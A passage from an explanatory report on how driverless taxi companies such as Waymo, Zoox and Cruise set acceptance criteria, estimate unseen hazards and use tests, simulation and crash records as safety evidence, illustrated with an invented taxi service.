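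The taxi company can adopt this rule, but the remote assistant must be able to see under the car. A behavioural hazard has led to an operational measure, which requires an architectural change, probably another camera.

According to Cruise, California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the state said Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles in November. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, closed its investigation in January 2025, and its *ODI Resume* (2025) recorded that Cruise had ceased business operations.

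### Estimating what nobody has found yet

The team's list will be incomplete, however careful the team is. Hawkins and colleagues say that nobody can describe every scenario in a setting as open as a city street, and a team won't have designed a safety measure for a scenario that nobody has identified. They recommend having an independent expert review the list, running simulations to look for missing cases, and comparing the list with what cars meet on the road. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) argues that some uncertainty about the open world will always remain. This uncertainty is one reason to monitor the fleet after launch.

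Under ISO 21448, engineers must evaluate the risk from known hazardous scenarios explicitly, but they need statistical testing to argue that the risk from unknown ones is low enough (*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, 2024). One useful statistic is how often new kinds of hazard turn up. When Waymo reviews a release, it considers how often its staff are still discovering new scenarios with a high potential for injury. If discoveries have become rare despite continued searching, there are probably fewer common hazards left to find.

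The Good-Turing estimator, which statisticians use to study rare words and undiscovered species, puts a number on this. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind:

> chance of something new ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ total number of observations

Suppose the taxi company has recorded 2,000 near-misses during testing and sorted them into 150 kinds, 40 of which have occurred only once. The chance that the next near-miss will be of a new kind is about 40 ÷ 2,000, or 2%. This estimate comes from treating each recorded near-miss in turn as if it were the next one. For 40 of the 2,000, the other 1,999 include none of the same kind. If the company later has 10,000 near-misses on record and only 30 kinds that have occurred once, the estimate falls to 0.3%.

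*STADS* (2018) applies the same formula to fuzzing, in which a program feeds software huge numbers of generated inputs to look for faults. In one example, the fuzzer was finding a new path through the code every 1.5 minutes after 12 hours of testing, but only every 15 minutes after 24 hours. A tester can use such figures to decide whether to continue.

Near-misses suit the method because they are much more common than crashes. Of the 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians that Cruise identified for the regulator, only five involved a collision.

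However, the estimate can mislead if the categories are too broad. If staff sort every near-miss into "pedestrian", "cyclist" or "vehicle", they will soon stop finding new kinds, although the streets are no safer. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore treats the choice of categories as a key step. It also extends the calculation to situations that have occurred fewer than some minimum number of times, since one or two examples are not enough to show that a system handles a situation reliably. The estimate also applies only to conditions like those in the records, so near-misses from dry summer days cannot show how many new kinds the taxis will meet in autumn rain.

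The formula's most important limitation is that it counts kinds of event regardless of severity. The remaining 0.3% could consist of scraped bumpers or include a person trapped under a car. Cruise estimated that its software fault could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles, which for the taxi service would be once every two to 20 years. Even at the higher rate, the service would have about a 61% chance of no such collision in its first year. A hazard this rare could easily be missing from the company's records at launch, so the team has to look for it with methods such as STPA and decision tables.

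## Acceptance criteria: what each release must meet

For each hazard on its list, the taxi company must decide how much residual risk it will accept and how it will check whether a release stays within that limit. It records these decisions as acceptance criteria.

### Criterion, indicator and target

An acceptance criterion is a condition that represents an acceptable level of risk. To apply it, engineers need an indicator, which they can measure, and a validation target, which the measurement must reach.

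Automatic emergency braking is a convenient example because it is much simpler than a whole driverless car. It brakes the car when its software predicts a crash. If the prediction is wrong, the car brakes unnecessarily and the driver behind may hit it. ISO 21448 includes a sample calculation for this hazard, and *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) sets it out step by step. With invented numbers, the result could look like this.

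| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Acceptance criterion | The car brakes for nothing no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions |
| Indicator | The number of unintended brakings during test drives on public roads |
| Validation target | None in 900,000 miles |

Suppose a country's drivers cover 300 billion miles a year and have a million rear-end collisions, or one every 300,000 miles. The criterion then allows one unintended braking every 300,000 miles. A test drive of that length would be too short, because a car exactly at the limit would have a 37% chance of completing it without an unintended braking. The standard gives a formula for a more reliable distance:

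> miles to drive without an event = −ln(α) ÷ accepted rate per mile

Here α is the highest acceptable chance of passing a car that is worse than the limit. If the engineers choose 5%, −ln(α) is about 3, so the car must cover 900,000 miles.

This target is cautious because most unintended braking hurts nobody, and engineers can adjust for that. If a vehicle is close behind in one case out of ten, and half of those cases end in a collision, only one unintended braking in 20 causes a crash. The accepted rate of unintended braking then rises twentyfold, and the test shrinks to 45,000 miles. But the engineers need good evidence for both fractions. If the software mostly brakes for nothing in dense traffic, where a vehicle is nearly always close behind, the shorter test could pass a dangerous car.

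The same criterion has different targets for different test methods. In a simulator, the target might be a pass rate across a set of scenarios. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) recommends giving each hazard its own criterion and targets, so that engineers can trace every test result back to a hazard.

Some criteria are qualitative, such as a requirement that staff thoroughly analyse the ways a door could trap a passenger. Favarò and colleagues note that even these need a measurable target, such as completing every planned analysis. ISO 21448 allows both qualitative and quantitative criteria. However, *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) points out that a company that writes its criterion as a probability of harm must estimate the residual risk in numbers.

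### Looking for gaps between the criteria

A company could have many sensible criteria and still overlook a whole type of danger. In 2023 Favarò and colleagues described five dimensions that Waymo uses to look for gaps in its criteria for behavioural hazards. The examples in the last column come from the invented taxi service.

| Dimension | What it distinguishes | A gap it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
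| Severity | Potential harm, from a scrape to a death | The company limits the number of collisions but not how bad they are |
| Role in the conflict | Whether the car started the conflict or responded to someone else's action | Every test begins with another driver's mistake, so none shows whether the taxi cuts in on cyclists |
| Type of capability | Obeying traffic rules, avoiding conflicts and avoiding collisions | The taxi always brakes in time, but it often has to because it follows too closely |
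| State of the system | Normal or degraded | Nobody has tested the taxi with a failed camera |
| Level of aggregation | A single event or a rate over many events | The average is good, but the taxi has driven straight through a red light |

To rate severity, Waymo draws on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which doctors and crash researchers use to score injuries from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal). Waymo assigns roles based on who acted surprisingly, not who was legally at fault. The initiator is the road user who first does something surprising, and the responder is the one who must react to it.

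It is hard to set criteria for degraded states because there may be no human equivalent to compare with. A burst tyre is much the same problem for a human driver as for a computer, but there are no human crash statistics comparable to a computer driving after one of its cameras fails.

Any one method covers only a small part of these dimensions. Leaving severity aside, two roles, three capabilities, two states and two levels of aggregation give 24 combinations. Waymo's collision avoidance testing covers one of them, so Waymo needs other criteria for the rest. The testing measures, in aggregate, how well a fully working car avoids collisions when someone else has started the conflict, and it gives less confidence about the most severe cases.

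This check has its own gap because none of the five dimensions records who gets hurt. A company could fill every combination with tests involving other cars and never test its vehicles around pedestrians. Waymo has a separate criterion to address this gap.

### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo published twelve criteria in 2025. According to its *Safe to Deploy*, the company applies them before it enters a new area, introduces a new vehicle or releases a software update that affects safety.

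Favarò and colleagues distinguish process criteria, which cover how thoroughly staff have done specified work, from criteria about the car's performance. Their examples of process criteria are system safety, verification and validation, risk management and field safety. Cybersecurity and conservative severity estimates fit best in the same group, because both depend on whether staff have assessed and dealt with known problems.

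| Process criterion | What Waymo checks | What it compares this with | Hazard class |
|---|---|---|---|
| System safety | Whether staff have analysed the causes of each hazard, estimated the risks and put safety measures in place | A risk target for each cause, and completion of the planned analyses | All three |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack on each known weakness would be, and how much damage it could do | A scale of cybersecurity risk, with further action on substantial risks | Architectural |
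| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests attached to each requirement | The pass mark for each test; staff track any failure that poses more than a "very low" risk | All three |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible harm from each bug found on the road or in simulation | Resolution of every bug within the scope of the review | Architectural and behavioural |
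| Risk management | Risks from requirements that are missing or too weak | A "very low" level of risk, and deadlines for resolving anything above it | All three |
| Field safety | New dangers that appear in service, and the health of the monitoring programme | The risks that Waymo has already accepted | All three |

The six performance criteria all serve behavioural hazards.

| Performance criterion | What Waymo measures | What it compares this with |
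|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance testing | How well the car avoids collisions that others initiate, or reduces their severity | A model of human driving, with a pass mark for each group of scenarios |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles at each level of severity | An adjusted human crash rate, and earlier releases |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars | Target rates that depend partly on the size of the fleet |
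| Rules of the road | Test scores for obeying traffic rules, and how often the car breaks the most important ones | Minimum scores and target rates |
| Vulnerable road users | How the car behaves close to pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | Targets that vary with the context |
| High severity | How many of the foreseeable high-injury scenarios the tests cover, and how the car performs in them | Minimum requirements for coverage and driving skill |

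All the performance criteria concern driving behaviour, so architectural and operational hazards are covered almost entirely by the process criteria. For a hazard such as a confused remote assistant, approval depends mostly on whether staff have analysed it properly and whether the relevant requirements have passed their tests. That leaves more room for oversights, because a team can complete all its planned analyses and still miss a necessary one. However, Waymo separately reviews whether its operations and incident management are ready for a release.

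Impeded progress is the criterion most relevant to the San Francisco power cut. Waymo includes the delay to other vehicles in this measure, and it considers the planned scale of deployment when it sets the target. Outsiders do not know whether Waymo also considered a power cut affecting hundreds of cars at once.

Waymo tests collision avoidance against a model called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), which represents a driver who is sober and already watching the danger. This is a more demanding benchmark than the average driver. Waymo scores the car as better than, equal to or worse than the model in each scenario, then grades the scenarios as a group, so good results in some can offset bad ones in others.

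Koopman considers the model simplistic because it covers only what a driver does once a conflict is visible. In the case of the pedestrian behind the van, the taxi cannot stop in time at 30 miles an hour, but neither can an attentive driver who starts at the same speed. The taxi could therefore match the benchmark and still hit the pedestrian, although a careful driver would have slowed down before reaching the van. Waymo would need to catch this fault under another criterion, such as the one for vulnerable road users.

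### The missing targets

Waymo withheld the targets, and the published high-severity criterion has "X%" in place of a number. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators should agree on minimum benchmarks, but only after a more precise discussion of which measurements to use. That is a reason not to propose a standard for everyone else, but it does not explain why Waymo could not publish its own numbers.

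Without them, an outsider cannot tell whether Waymo requires a pedestrian injury rate half that of human drivers or only just below theirs. An outsider also cannot check whether a particular release met all twelve targets, or whether Waymo has relaxed any of them since the previous release. Waymo has not published them since, and in a post of 24 September 2026 it still referred readers to the 2025 paper for its criteria.

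Waymo's *Safety Impact* reports seven crashes that injured pedestrians in 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, and estimates that human drivers would have had 93 over the same distance. Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require, so other researchers can repeat it. The figures are good evidence that past releases drove well, but they do not show how high a predicted crash rate would have to be for Waymo to reject the next release.

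### Adding up the results or weighing them

A release can do well on some criteria and badly on others, so a company needs a way to reach a single decision.

At Waymo, senior staff judge all twelve results together qualitatively. Favarò and colleagues explain that no criterion dominates the others, although some may carry more weight and new ones are used only for information at first. Missing one target seldom amounts to an unreasonable risk, but a single event can block a release and has done so. They think such different kinds of risk cannot yet be added up in a fully quantitative way.

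The argument for judgement is that experienced people can notice problems that a total would hide. Suppose the taxi company's predicted injury rate is acceptable, but three of its last ten near-misses involved people in wheelchairs. Those events would barely change the rate, but a reviewer could hold the release until engineers found out why they happened. However, a reviewer can also explain away a bad result, particularly if the launch date is close. Two honest groups could also reach opposite decisions from the same results, and an outsider could not repeat their reasoning to see who was right.

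Zoox adds up its estimates of the risk from its driving software, its vehicle and its operations, including mistakes by remote staff, according to its framework, which CleanTechnica reprinted. This gives the expected number of miles per collision, per injury and per death, for everyone involved and not just passengers. These figures must meet Zoox's targets before the company makes any safety-relevant change to software, hardware or operations.

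An invented example shows how the sum works. Zoox's miles per event have to be turned into rates before anyone can add them.

| Source of risk | Miles per injury | Injuries per million miles |
|---|---:|---:|
| Driving software | 2 million | 0.5 |
| Vehicle | 10 million | 0.1 |
| Operations | 5 million | 0.2 |
| Total | 1.25 million | 0.8 |

If the target is at least a million miles per injury, this release passes. The table also helps the company decide what to improve, since halving the software risk would reduce the total risk more than eliminating every vehicle fault. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), traditional risk management normally combines individual risks before deciding whether to accept the whole. Combining them prevents a company from accepting many small risks one at a time without noticing that they add up to a large one.

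But a large error in the least certain part can make the whole sum wrong. If the true risk from operations were three times the estimate, the total would be 1.2 injuries per million miles and the release should have failed. An error of that size is plausible, because a company has much less data on how remote staff behave in an emergency than on how its brakes wear out. The parts may also interact. In the San Francisco power cut, the cars' requests for help and the limited number of staff became a serious problem only in combination.

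Hommes said that Zoox's 3 million miles of driving give "quite a high confidence" in its prediction. That may be true for minor collisions, but mileage alone cannot justify such confidence about serious injuries. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the cities where it operates have 0.21 crashes involving a serious injury or worse per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would average fewer than one such crash in 3 million miles, so the absence of one over that distance is weak evidence that Zoox's cars are safer.

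A sum of injury rates can also miss plainly dangerous behaviour. On 20 June 2026 an empty Zoox taxi drove through heavy smoke into an active fire scene. Nobody was injured and Zoox found no similar event, so the incident would hardly have changed the expected number of injuries per mile. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) records that Zoox's safety committee still decided to recall the software on all 105 vehicles. The committee used the kind of judgement that Waymo relies on. Zoox acknowledges that its summed injury rate does not adequately cover rare situations, and it also requires the car to do at least as well as human drivers in a separate set of simulated situations.

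The two methods are therefore more alike than they first appear. Waymo calculates a predicted collision rate but treats it as one result among twelve, while Zoox puts its total first and adds other tests. Like Waymo, Zoox withholds its numbers, so outsiders cannot check either company's decisions.

Koopman objects to any single weighted total because safety gains for one group can then offset losses for another. If a pedestrian's death should count for more than a passenger's, someone also has to decide how much more. Koopman's own list of conditions avoids these problems because a fleet must meet every one, an approach the economist Herbert Simon called "satisficing". The objection also applies to Waymo's method, to the extent that good results elsewhere can make up for a missed target.

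Strict thresholds can also block safe releases. Suppose a safe release must pass twelve independent tests, each with a 5% chance of wrongly failing it. It would fail at least one test 46% of the time, and the company would then spend months looking for faults that did not exist. It makes sense to set a few thresholds that nothing can offset, for the harms that matter most, and to use judgement for the rest.

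### The taxi service's pedestrian criterion

The taxi company sets one of those few thresholds for pedestrian injuries. It considers the risk unreasonable if its taxis expose any group of road users to more danger than human drivers do, so a low injury rate among passengers cannot make up for a high one among pedestrians.

| Element | The taxi service's choice |
|---|---|
| Acceptance criterion | The service injures no more pedestrians than careful and competent drivers would on the same streets |
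| Indicator | Predicted collisions that injure a pedestrian, per million miles |
| Human benchmark | 0.2 per million miles |
| Validation target | At most 0.1 per million miles |

The benchmark is an invented average for all human drivers on the city's streets. Careful drivers do better, but crash records rarely distinguish them from other drivers. The company therefore sets its target at half the benchmark. The factor of two is a judgement that the company has to justify in the safety case.

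Human drivers covering the service's 5 million miles a year would have about one such collision annually, while taxis meeting the target rate would have one every two years. The company would need years of collision counts to learn much, so at first it has to rely on a rate predicted from simulation and testing.

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that a credible target should reflect the conditions in which the cars will drive and who would bear the risk, although a national average would be easier to find. Waymo puts the human benchmark for crashes with any reported injury at 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. A fleet with three such crashes per million miles would have 55% fewer than human drivers in San Francisco but 54% more in Phoenix. For pedestrian injuries, Waymo's figures imply a human rate of about 0.34 per million miles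 across its five areas. A company in one of those areas that used 0.2 instead would be setting itself a stricter test than one based on local crash data.

Unreported crashes also affect the benchmark. Waymo raises its benchmark for injury crashes because an estimated 32% are never reported to the police. If the taxi company's 0.2 is an uncorrected figure from police records, the same correction would raise it to 0.29, and half of that would be about 0.15. The company has to state which figure it is using. It also has to define an injury, decide whether to count collisions that were the pedestrian's fault, and explain how it will allow for uncertainty in the prediction.

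This criterion sets a rate, so single events need separate criteria. A fleet could meet the 0.1 target even if one of its taxis moved with a person trapped underneath. The company therefore makes its rule about staying still after a collision a separate criterion. Other road users, such as cyclists, need their own criteria and targets.

### Why the target comes first

The company must set the target before it sees any results. Suppose it waits, and the prediction for release 1 is 0.13. One person points out that this is still 35% better than human drivers. Another suggests leaving out a few simulated collisions in which the pedestrian crossed against the signal, and a third finds crash data from another district that would raise the benchmark. Each suggestion may be reasonable, but nobody would have looked for these arguments if the prediction had been 0.09, so the team would be choosing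 its definition of success to fit the result.

We can calculate how much harm this does in the case of the emergency brakes. The car had to drive 900,000 miles without an unintended braking, and a car exactly at the limit had a 5% chance of passing. Suppose there is one unintended braking. A test designed from the start to allow one would need about 1.42 million miles, so the engineers extend the test to that distance and pass the car if there isn't a second. A car at the limit now has about a 7.6% chance of passing, roughly one and a half times the intended 5%, and each further extension would raise it. This is why Betschinske and colleagues do not allow engineers to extend such a test after a failure. If the event could have been serious, the engineers must change the system and start again.

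Other statistical designs let engineers look at the data partway through a test, but the engineers must choose the stopping rules in advance. Waymo likewise sets or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation cycle. If the taxi company learns that 0.2 was the wrong benchmark, it can still change the target for release 2, provided it records the reason and makes the change before anyone has seen how release 2 performs.

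## Evidence: what tests, simulation and road miles can show

The taxi company has promised that its cars will hit and injure no more than 0.1 pedestrians per million miles. It needs evidence that release 1 will meet that limit, and it needs most of this evidence before the service opens, when its cars have not yet driven a mile without a person at the wheel.

### Kinds of evidence

The company can draw on five kinds of evidence. Here is what each could contribute in the case of the pedestrian who steps out from behind a van.

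| Kind of evidence | What the company could learn | What it still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement check | The software slows the taxi to 20 miles an hour beside vehicles that hide the pavement | Whether 20 is slow enough |
| Track test | A real taxi stops for a dummy that slides out 40 feet ahead | How the taxi copes with other distances, weather, clothing and ways of moving |
| Simulation | How the software handles thousands of such variations | Whether real cars, sensors and people behave like the simulated ones |
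| Supervised driving | How often people in this city step out from behind vehicles, and how the taxi responds | What would have happened if the safety driver had not taken over |
| Driverless driving | How many people the service hits | How common the rarest harms are, until the cars have driven a very long way |

A system can pass a requirement check and still be unsafe if the requirement is flawed. The Cruise car that dragged a woman along the street would have passed a check for whether it pulled over after a side impact.

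Supervised driving has a different weakness, because a good safety driver makes the software look better than it is. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) addressed this by simulating what the car would have done by itself whenever the operator had taken over. They published the predicted collisions alongside the real ones. The software had avoided some common types of human crash, such as running off the road, but not all of the collisions that other drivers initiated. The method is sensible, but it turns part of the road evidence into simulation evidence, since someone has to model how the other road users would have reacted.

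### How many miles are enough

The most direct way to measure a crash rate is to drive and count. If a fleet's true rate is *r* events per mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without an event is e^(−rn). Setting this chance to 5% gives the same factor of 3 as in the emergency braking test, and a simple rule for a fleet with a clean record:

> 95% upper bound on the rate ≈ 3 ÷ miles driven without an event

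Suppose the taxis injure no pedestrians in the 5 million miles they drive in their first year. The upper bound on their injury rate is then 0.6 per million miles, three times the human benchmark of 0.2. Human drivers would have a 37% chance of injuring no pedestrians over the same distance, so the result would prove very little.

The same rule gives the distance needed for stronger claims. The benchmark for deaths is the 2024 US rate of 1.20 per 100 million miles, based on 39,345 road deaths.

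| Claim | Highest rate allowed | Miles without an event | Years for the taxi service |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No more pedestrian injuries than human drivers | 0.2 per million miles | 15 million | 3 |
| The company's pedestrian target | 0.1 per million miles | 30 million | 6 |
| No more deaths than the US average | 1.2 per 100 million miles | 250 million | 50 |
| Half the US average for deaths | 0.6 per 100 million miles | 500 million | 100 |

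Even a very good fleet would probably fail these tests. If the taxis' true rate were 0.05 per million miles, half the target, they would have only a 22% chance of driving 30 million miles without injuring a pedestrian. With one injury, the upper bound rises to about 4.7 ÷ *n*, and the company would need 47 million miles to show that it meets the target, which would take more than nine years.

The calculation also assumes that the cars, software and streets stay the same throughout, but they will change. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, one contributor defends the calculation because a claim that fails even under ideal assumptions is overoptimistic. The contributor's example is the claim that commercial aviation has at most a one in a billion chance of an accident per hour. The calculation would require 3 billion flight hours without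 an accident to support this claim, so test flights before certification add almost nothing to confidence in it.

The taxi company is in a similar position. Suppose it has driven a million supervised miles and injured no pedestrians. Its upper bound is 3 per million miles, 30 times the target, and it has to close that gap by other means before launch. One way is to split the rate into two parts that it can measure sooner:

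> injuries per mile = dangerous situations per mile × share of them that end in an injury

Suppose people stepped out from behind parked vehicles 50 times in those million miles. If one such situation in 1,000 ended in an injury, the taxis would cause 0.05 of these injuries per million miles, which is half of what the target allows. To show that the share is no higher than one in 1,000, the company needs about 3,000 of these situations without an injury. It would have to drive about 60 million miles to meet that many on the road, but a simulator can run them quickly.

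The simulated cases must be as varied and as difficult as the real ones. Running one easy case 3,000 times would show no more than running it once. The company must also repeat the exercise for every other kind of conflict with pedestrians and leave some allowance for kinds nobody has found.

### Testing against an attentive driver

Waymo's collision avoidance testing is a well-documented example of this kind of evidence. Engineers test the software, mostly in simulation, in urgent situations caused by another road user and compare it with NIEON, a model of an attentive driver. They record whether each would collide and whether the collision would injure anyone. Waymo bases the model's response time, steering and braking on recordings of people driving in ordinary traffic.

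NIEON has no fixed reaction time. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* explains that its response time increases in a straight line with the "ramp-up time", roughly the time a danger takes to become obvious. With invented numbers, the formula could be:

> response time = 0.5 seconds + 0.6 × ramp-up time

This driver responds after 0.8 seconds if a car shoots out of a side street and the danger is plain within half a second. The response takes 1.7 seconds if a car drifts slowly across the lane line and the danger takes two seconds to become plain.

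Engineers can make the test harder by lowering the first number in the formula, which has much the same effect as choosing a driver from a quicker percentile of the population. At 30 miles an hour, a cut of 0.2 seconds means the car travels about nine feet less before the driver responds, which can turn a collision into a near-miss. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), Waymo sets this number for each group of scenarios at the minimum it considers necessary to avoid unreasonable risk. Whether the software beats NIEON therefore depends partly on how quick a driver Waymo chose.

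Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with its software. Waymo found that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. In 2022, Waymo published a comparison with NIEON on 16 crashes in the responding role. The software avoided 12 and NIEON avoided 10.

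A difference of two crashes is too small to establish that the software is better than an attentive driver. A car can avoid starting most of these crashes by keeping to the speed limit and stopping at red lights, so the perfect score in the other role is weaker evidence than it appears. Human drivers caused every crash in the set, so the results cannot reveal mistakes that only a computer would make, such as driving off with someone trapped underneath.

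### Whether to believe the simulator

A small error in a simulator can reverse a result. At 20 miles an hour, the taxi needs about 34 feet to stop on a dry road, but about 41 feet if a wet road cuts its braking from 0.7 g to 0.5 g. If a pedestrian steps out 40 feet ahead, the taxi stops in time on the dry road but hits them at about 5 miles an hour on the wet one. If the simulator used dry-road braking for rainy scenes, it would report thousands of successful stops that the real taxi could not repeat.

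The company can look for such errors by running the same manoeuvre on a track and in the simulator. It should record the simulator's prediction before the track test, so that nobody can adjust the model to fit the track result and then count the match as a success. It also has to compare what the software detects in each, because a simulated pedestrian may be easier to recognise than a real one in a dark coat. The simulated result could then be wrong even if the braking model were perfect.

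On 7 October, ISO (2026) published ISO/PAS 34506, the first international standard for judging a simulator. It covers a simulator's performance, development and use, according to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*. The UN rules adopted in June require manufacturers to combine virtual, track and road tests and to show that their test environments are credible. Manufacturers can use the new standard to help show this.

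The standard applies to both open-loop and closed-loop testing. In an open-loop test, engineers might feed the software recorded sensor data and check what it detects, but the software's decisions do not change the recording. In a closed-loop test, the taxi brakes, the scene changes, and the software has to respond to the change. Only closed-loop tests can show whether a collision would have happened, but they need models of how other people would react.

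ISO's standard does not cover the validation of individual models, such as those of a sensor or the vehicle's movement, so the taxi company would need separate evidence that its braking model is right in the rain. The standard also does not cover the performance of the driving system, which a trustworthy simulator can still show to be dangerous.

### Machine-learned components

The taxi recognises pedestrians with a machine-learned component, which engineers trained on examples instead of writing its rules by hand. They cannot check by reading it that it will recognise a person with an umbrella, so the company needs evidence about the training in addition to test results.

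AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, divides this work into six stages. The taxi company could apply them to its pedestrian detector as follows.

1. **Scope.** The team describes what the detector does in the taxi and which hazards its mistakes could cause.
2. **Requirements.** The taxi must start braking within half a second, so the team requires the detector to register a pedestrian within 0.3 seconds.
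3. **Data.** The team explains why its images are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Images from sunny suburbs would not do for a city with wet winters.
4. **Training.** The team justifies its choice of model and the way it trained it.
5. **Verification.** Testers use images that the developers have not seen, because a detector can do well on familiar images without having learned to recognise people in general.
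6. **Deployment.** The team checks that the detector still works with the taxi's own cameras and computer, and that the rest of the system can cope with its remaining errors.

At each stage, the team writes down its reasoning along with the evidence, and the result becomes part of the safety case.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, addresses similar topics for road vehicles. It builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, which cover malfunctions and functional insufficiencies respectively. Developers who follow it derive the AI component's requirements from those for the whole vehicle, manage their data sets throughout the component's life, analyse how its errors could lead to harm, and monitor it in use.

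Neither document sets a general pass mark for accuracy, and a single pass mark would not mean much. Suppose one detector misses 1% of images at random. Most of its misses do no harm, because it gets another image a fraction of a second later. Another detector also misses 1% of images, but that 1% is every image of a person in a wheelchair, so a taxi using it could run someone over. The company has to test the detector separately on each group of people and each condition that matters, and then test the whole taxi.

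### Waymo's crash record

After launch, a company can start to compare its predictions with real crashes. The taxi service would need 54 years to drive the 271.3 million driverless miles that Waymo had driven by June 2026.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
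| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist injured | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 8 | 43 | 82% | 63–92% |

The counts in the first three rows are calculated from the percentages and numbers of avoided crashes that Waymo publishes. Waymo shows its intervals only as bars on graphs, so the intervals in the table were calculated from the counts using the exact Poisson method, which Waymo uses for its crash rates. They don't include uncertainty in the human benchmark.

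Waymo counts its crashes regardless of who was at fault. The human benchmark comes from police reports and mileage data for the same counties, excluding freeways, and Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Waymo raises the benchmark to account for unreported crashes only in the "any injury" category. It cannot adjust for the time of day because the mileage data are annual averages. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, presented the method in a peer-reviewed journal when the fleet had driven 56.7 million miles.

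The comparison also depends on whether crashes or crashed vehicles are counted. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. Waymo counts crashed vehicles for both its own fleet and human drivers. If it compared its crashed vehicles per mile with human crashes per mile, its fleet would look nearly twice as bad as it is.

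Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports Waymo's claim that its taxis are "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver". This fits the figures for serious-injury crashes, of which human drivers would have had about 19 times as many, but those figures rest on only three Waymo crashes. For crashes causing any injury, human drivers would have had between five and six times as many.

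The improvement also differs by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 for human drivers. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of all injury crashes involving Waymo's cars.

The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* defends Waymo's safety record but concedes that outside analysis would be more credible. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, has since published such an analysis. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the official descriptions of driverless-car incidents from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They counted 64 such crashes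 in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's was 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%).

Their method is subjective, though they counted every "maybe" against Waymo. They also found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. So in many of the remaining front-to-rear crashes, someone else probably hit the Waymo.

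The estimates are much less certain for smaller groups. Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but this was based on two crashes. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher, based on three crashes, with an interval from 62% lower to 269% higher. Waymo's later figures cover many more miles and are much better evidence about cyclists.

### The dispute over the record

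Yoshida and Koopman argue in *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success* that major software changes tend to invalidate the evidence from miles a fleet has already driven. Koopman adds that new vehicle equipment and new areas can also weaken predictions. Waymo replies that researchers routinely group different versions of a technology, as in studies of automatic emergency braking, and that smaller groups would give less certain results. Waymo uses its safety framework, not past crash rates, to approve each new release.

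This answers the objection as far as the past is concerned. The pooled figures fairly measure what Waymo's fleet has done so far, and a long run of good releases is some evidence that the company's approval process works. But a serious fault in the latest release might barely affect a total that goes back years.

Koopman has also objected that driverless cars cover many miles with nobody inside, which lowers the number of injuries without any improvement in driving. Teoh and colleagues did find this effect. In their study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, and 81% of the crashes with empty cars caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those with people on board. However, the effect cannot explain most of the difference from human drivers. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes in which one deployed were also down by 82%. Empty cars can also injure pedestrians.

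The choice of benchmark is harder to settle. Koopman objects that the human fleet includes drunk drivers and 20-year-old cars. Waymo cites a 25-million-mile insurance study it did with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than people driving recent models, so the age of the cars seems to explain little of the gap. Waymo has no comparable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state.

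Estimates of the human benchmark for San Francisco vary widely. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate of injury crashes at 1.27 per million miles, using police reports from the whole urban area. Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71, after allowing for unreported crashes and for the busy districts where its cars drive. The two analyses also count Waymo's crashes differently. Both favour Waymo, by 76% and 90%, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

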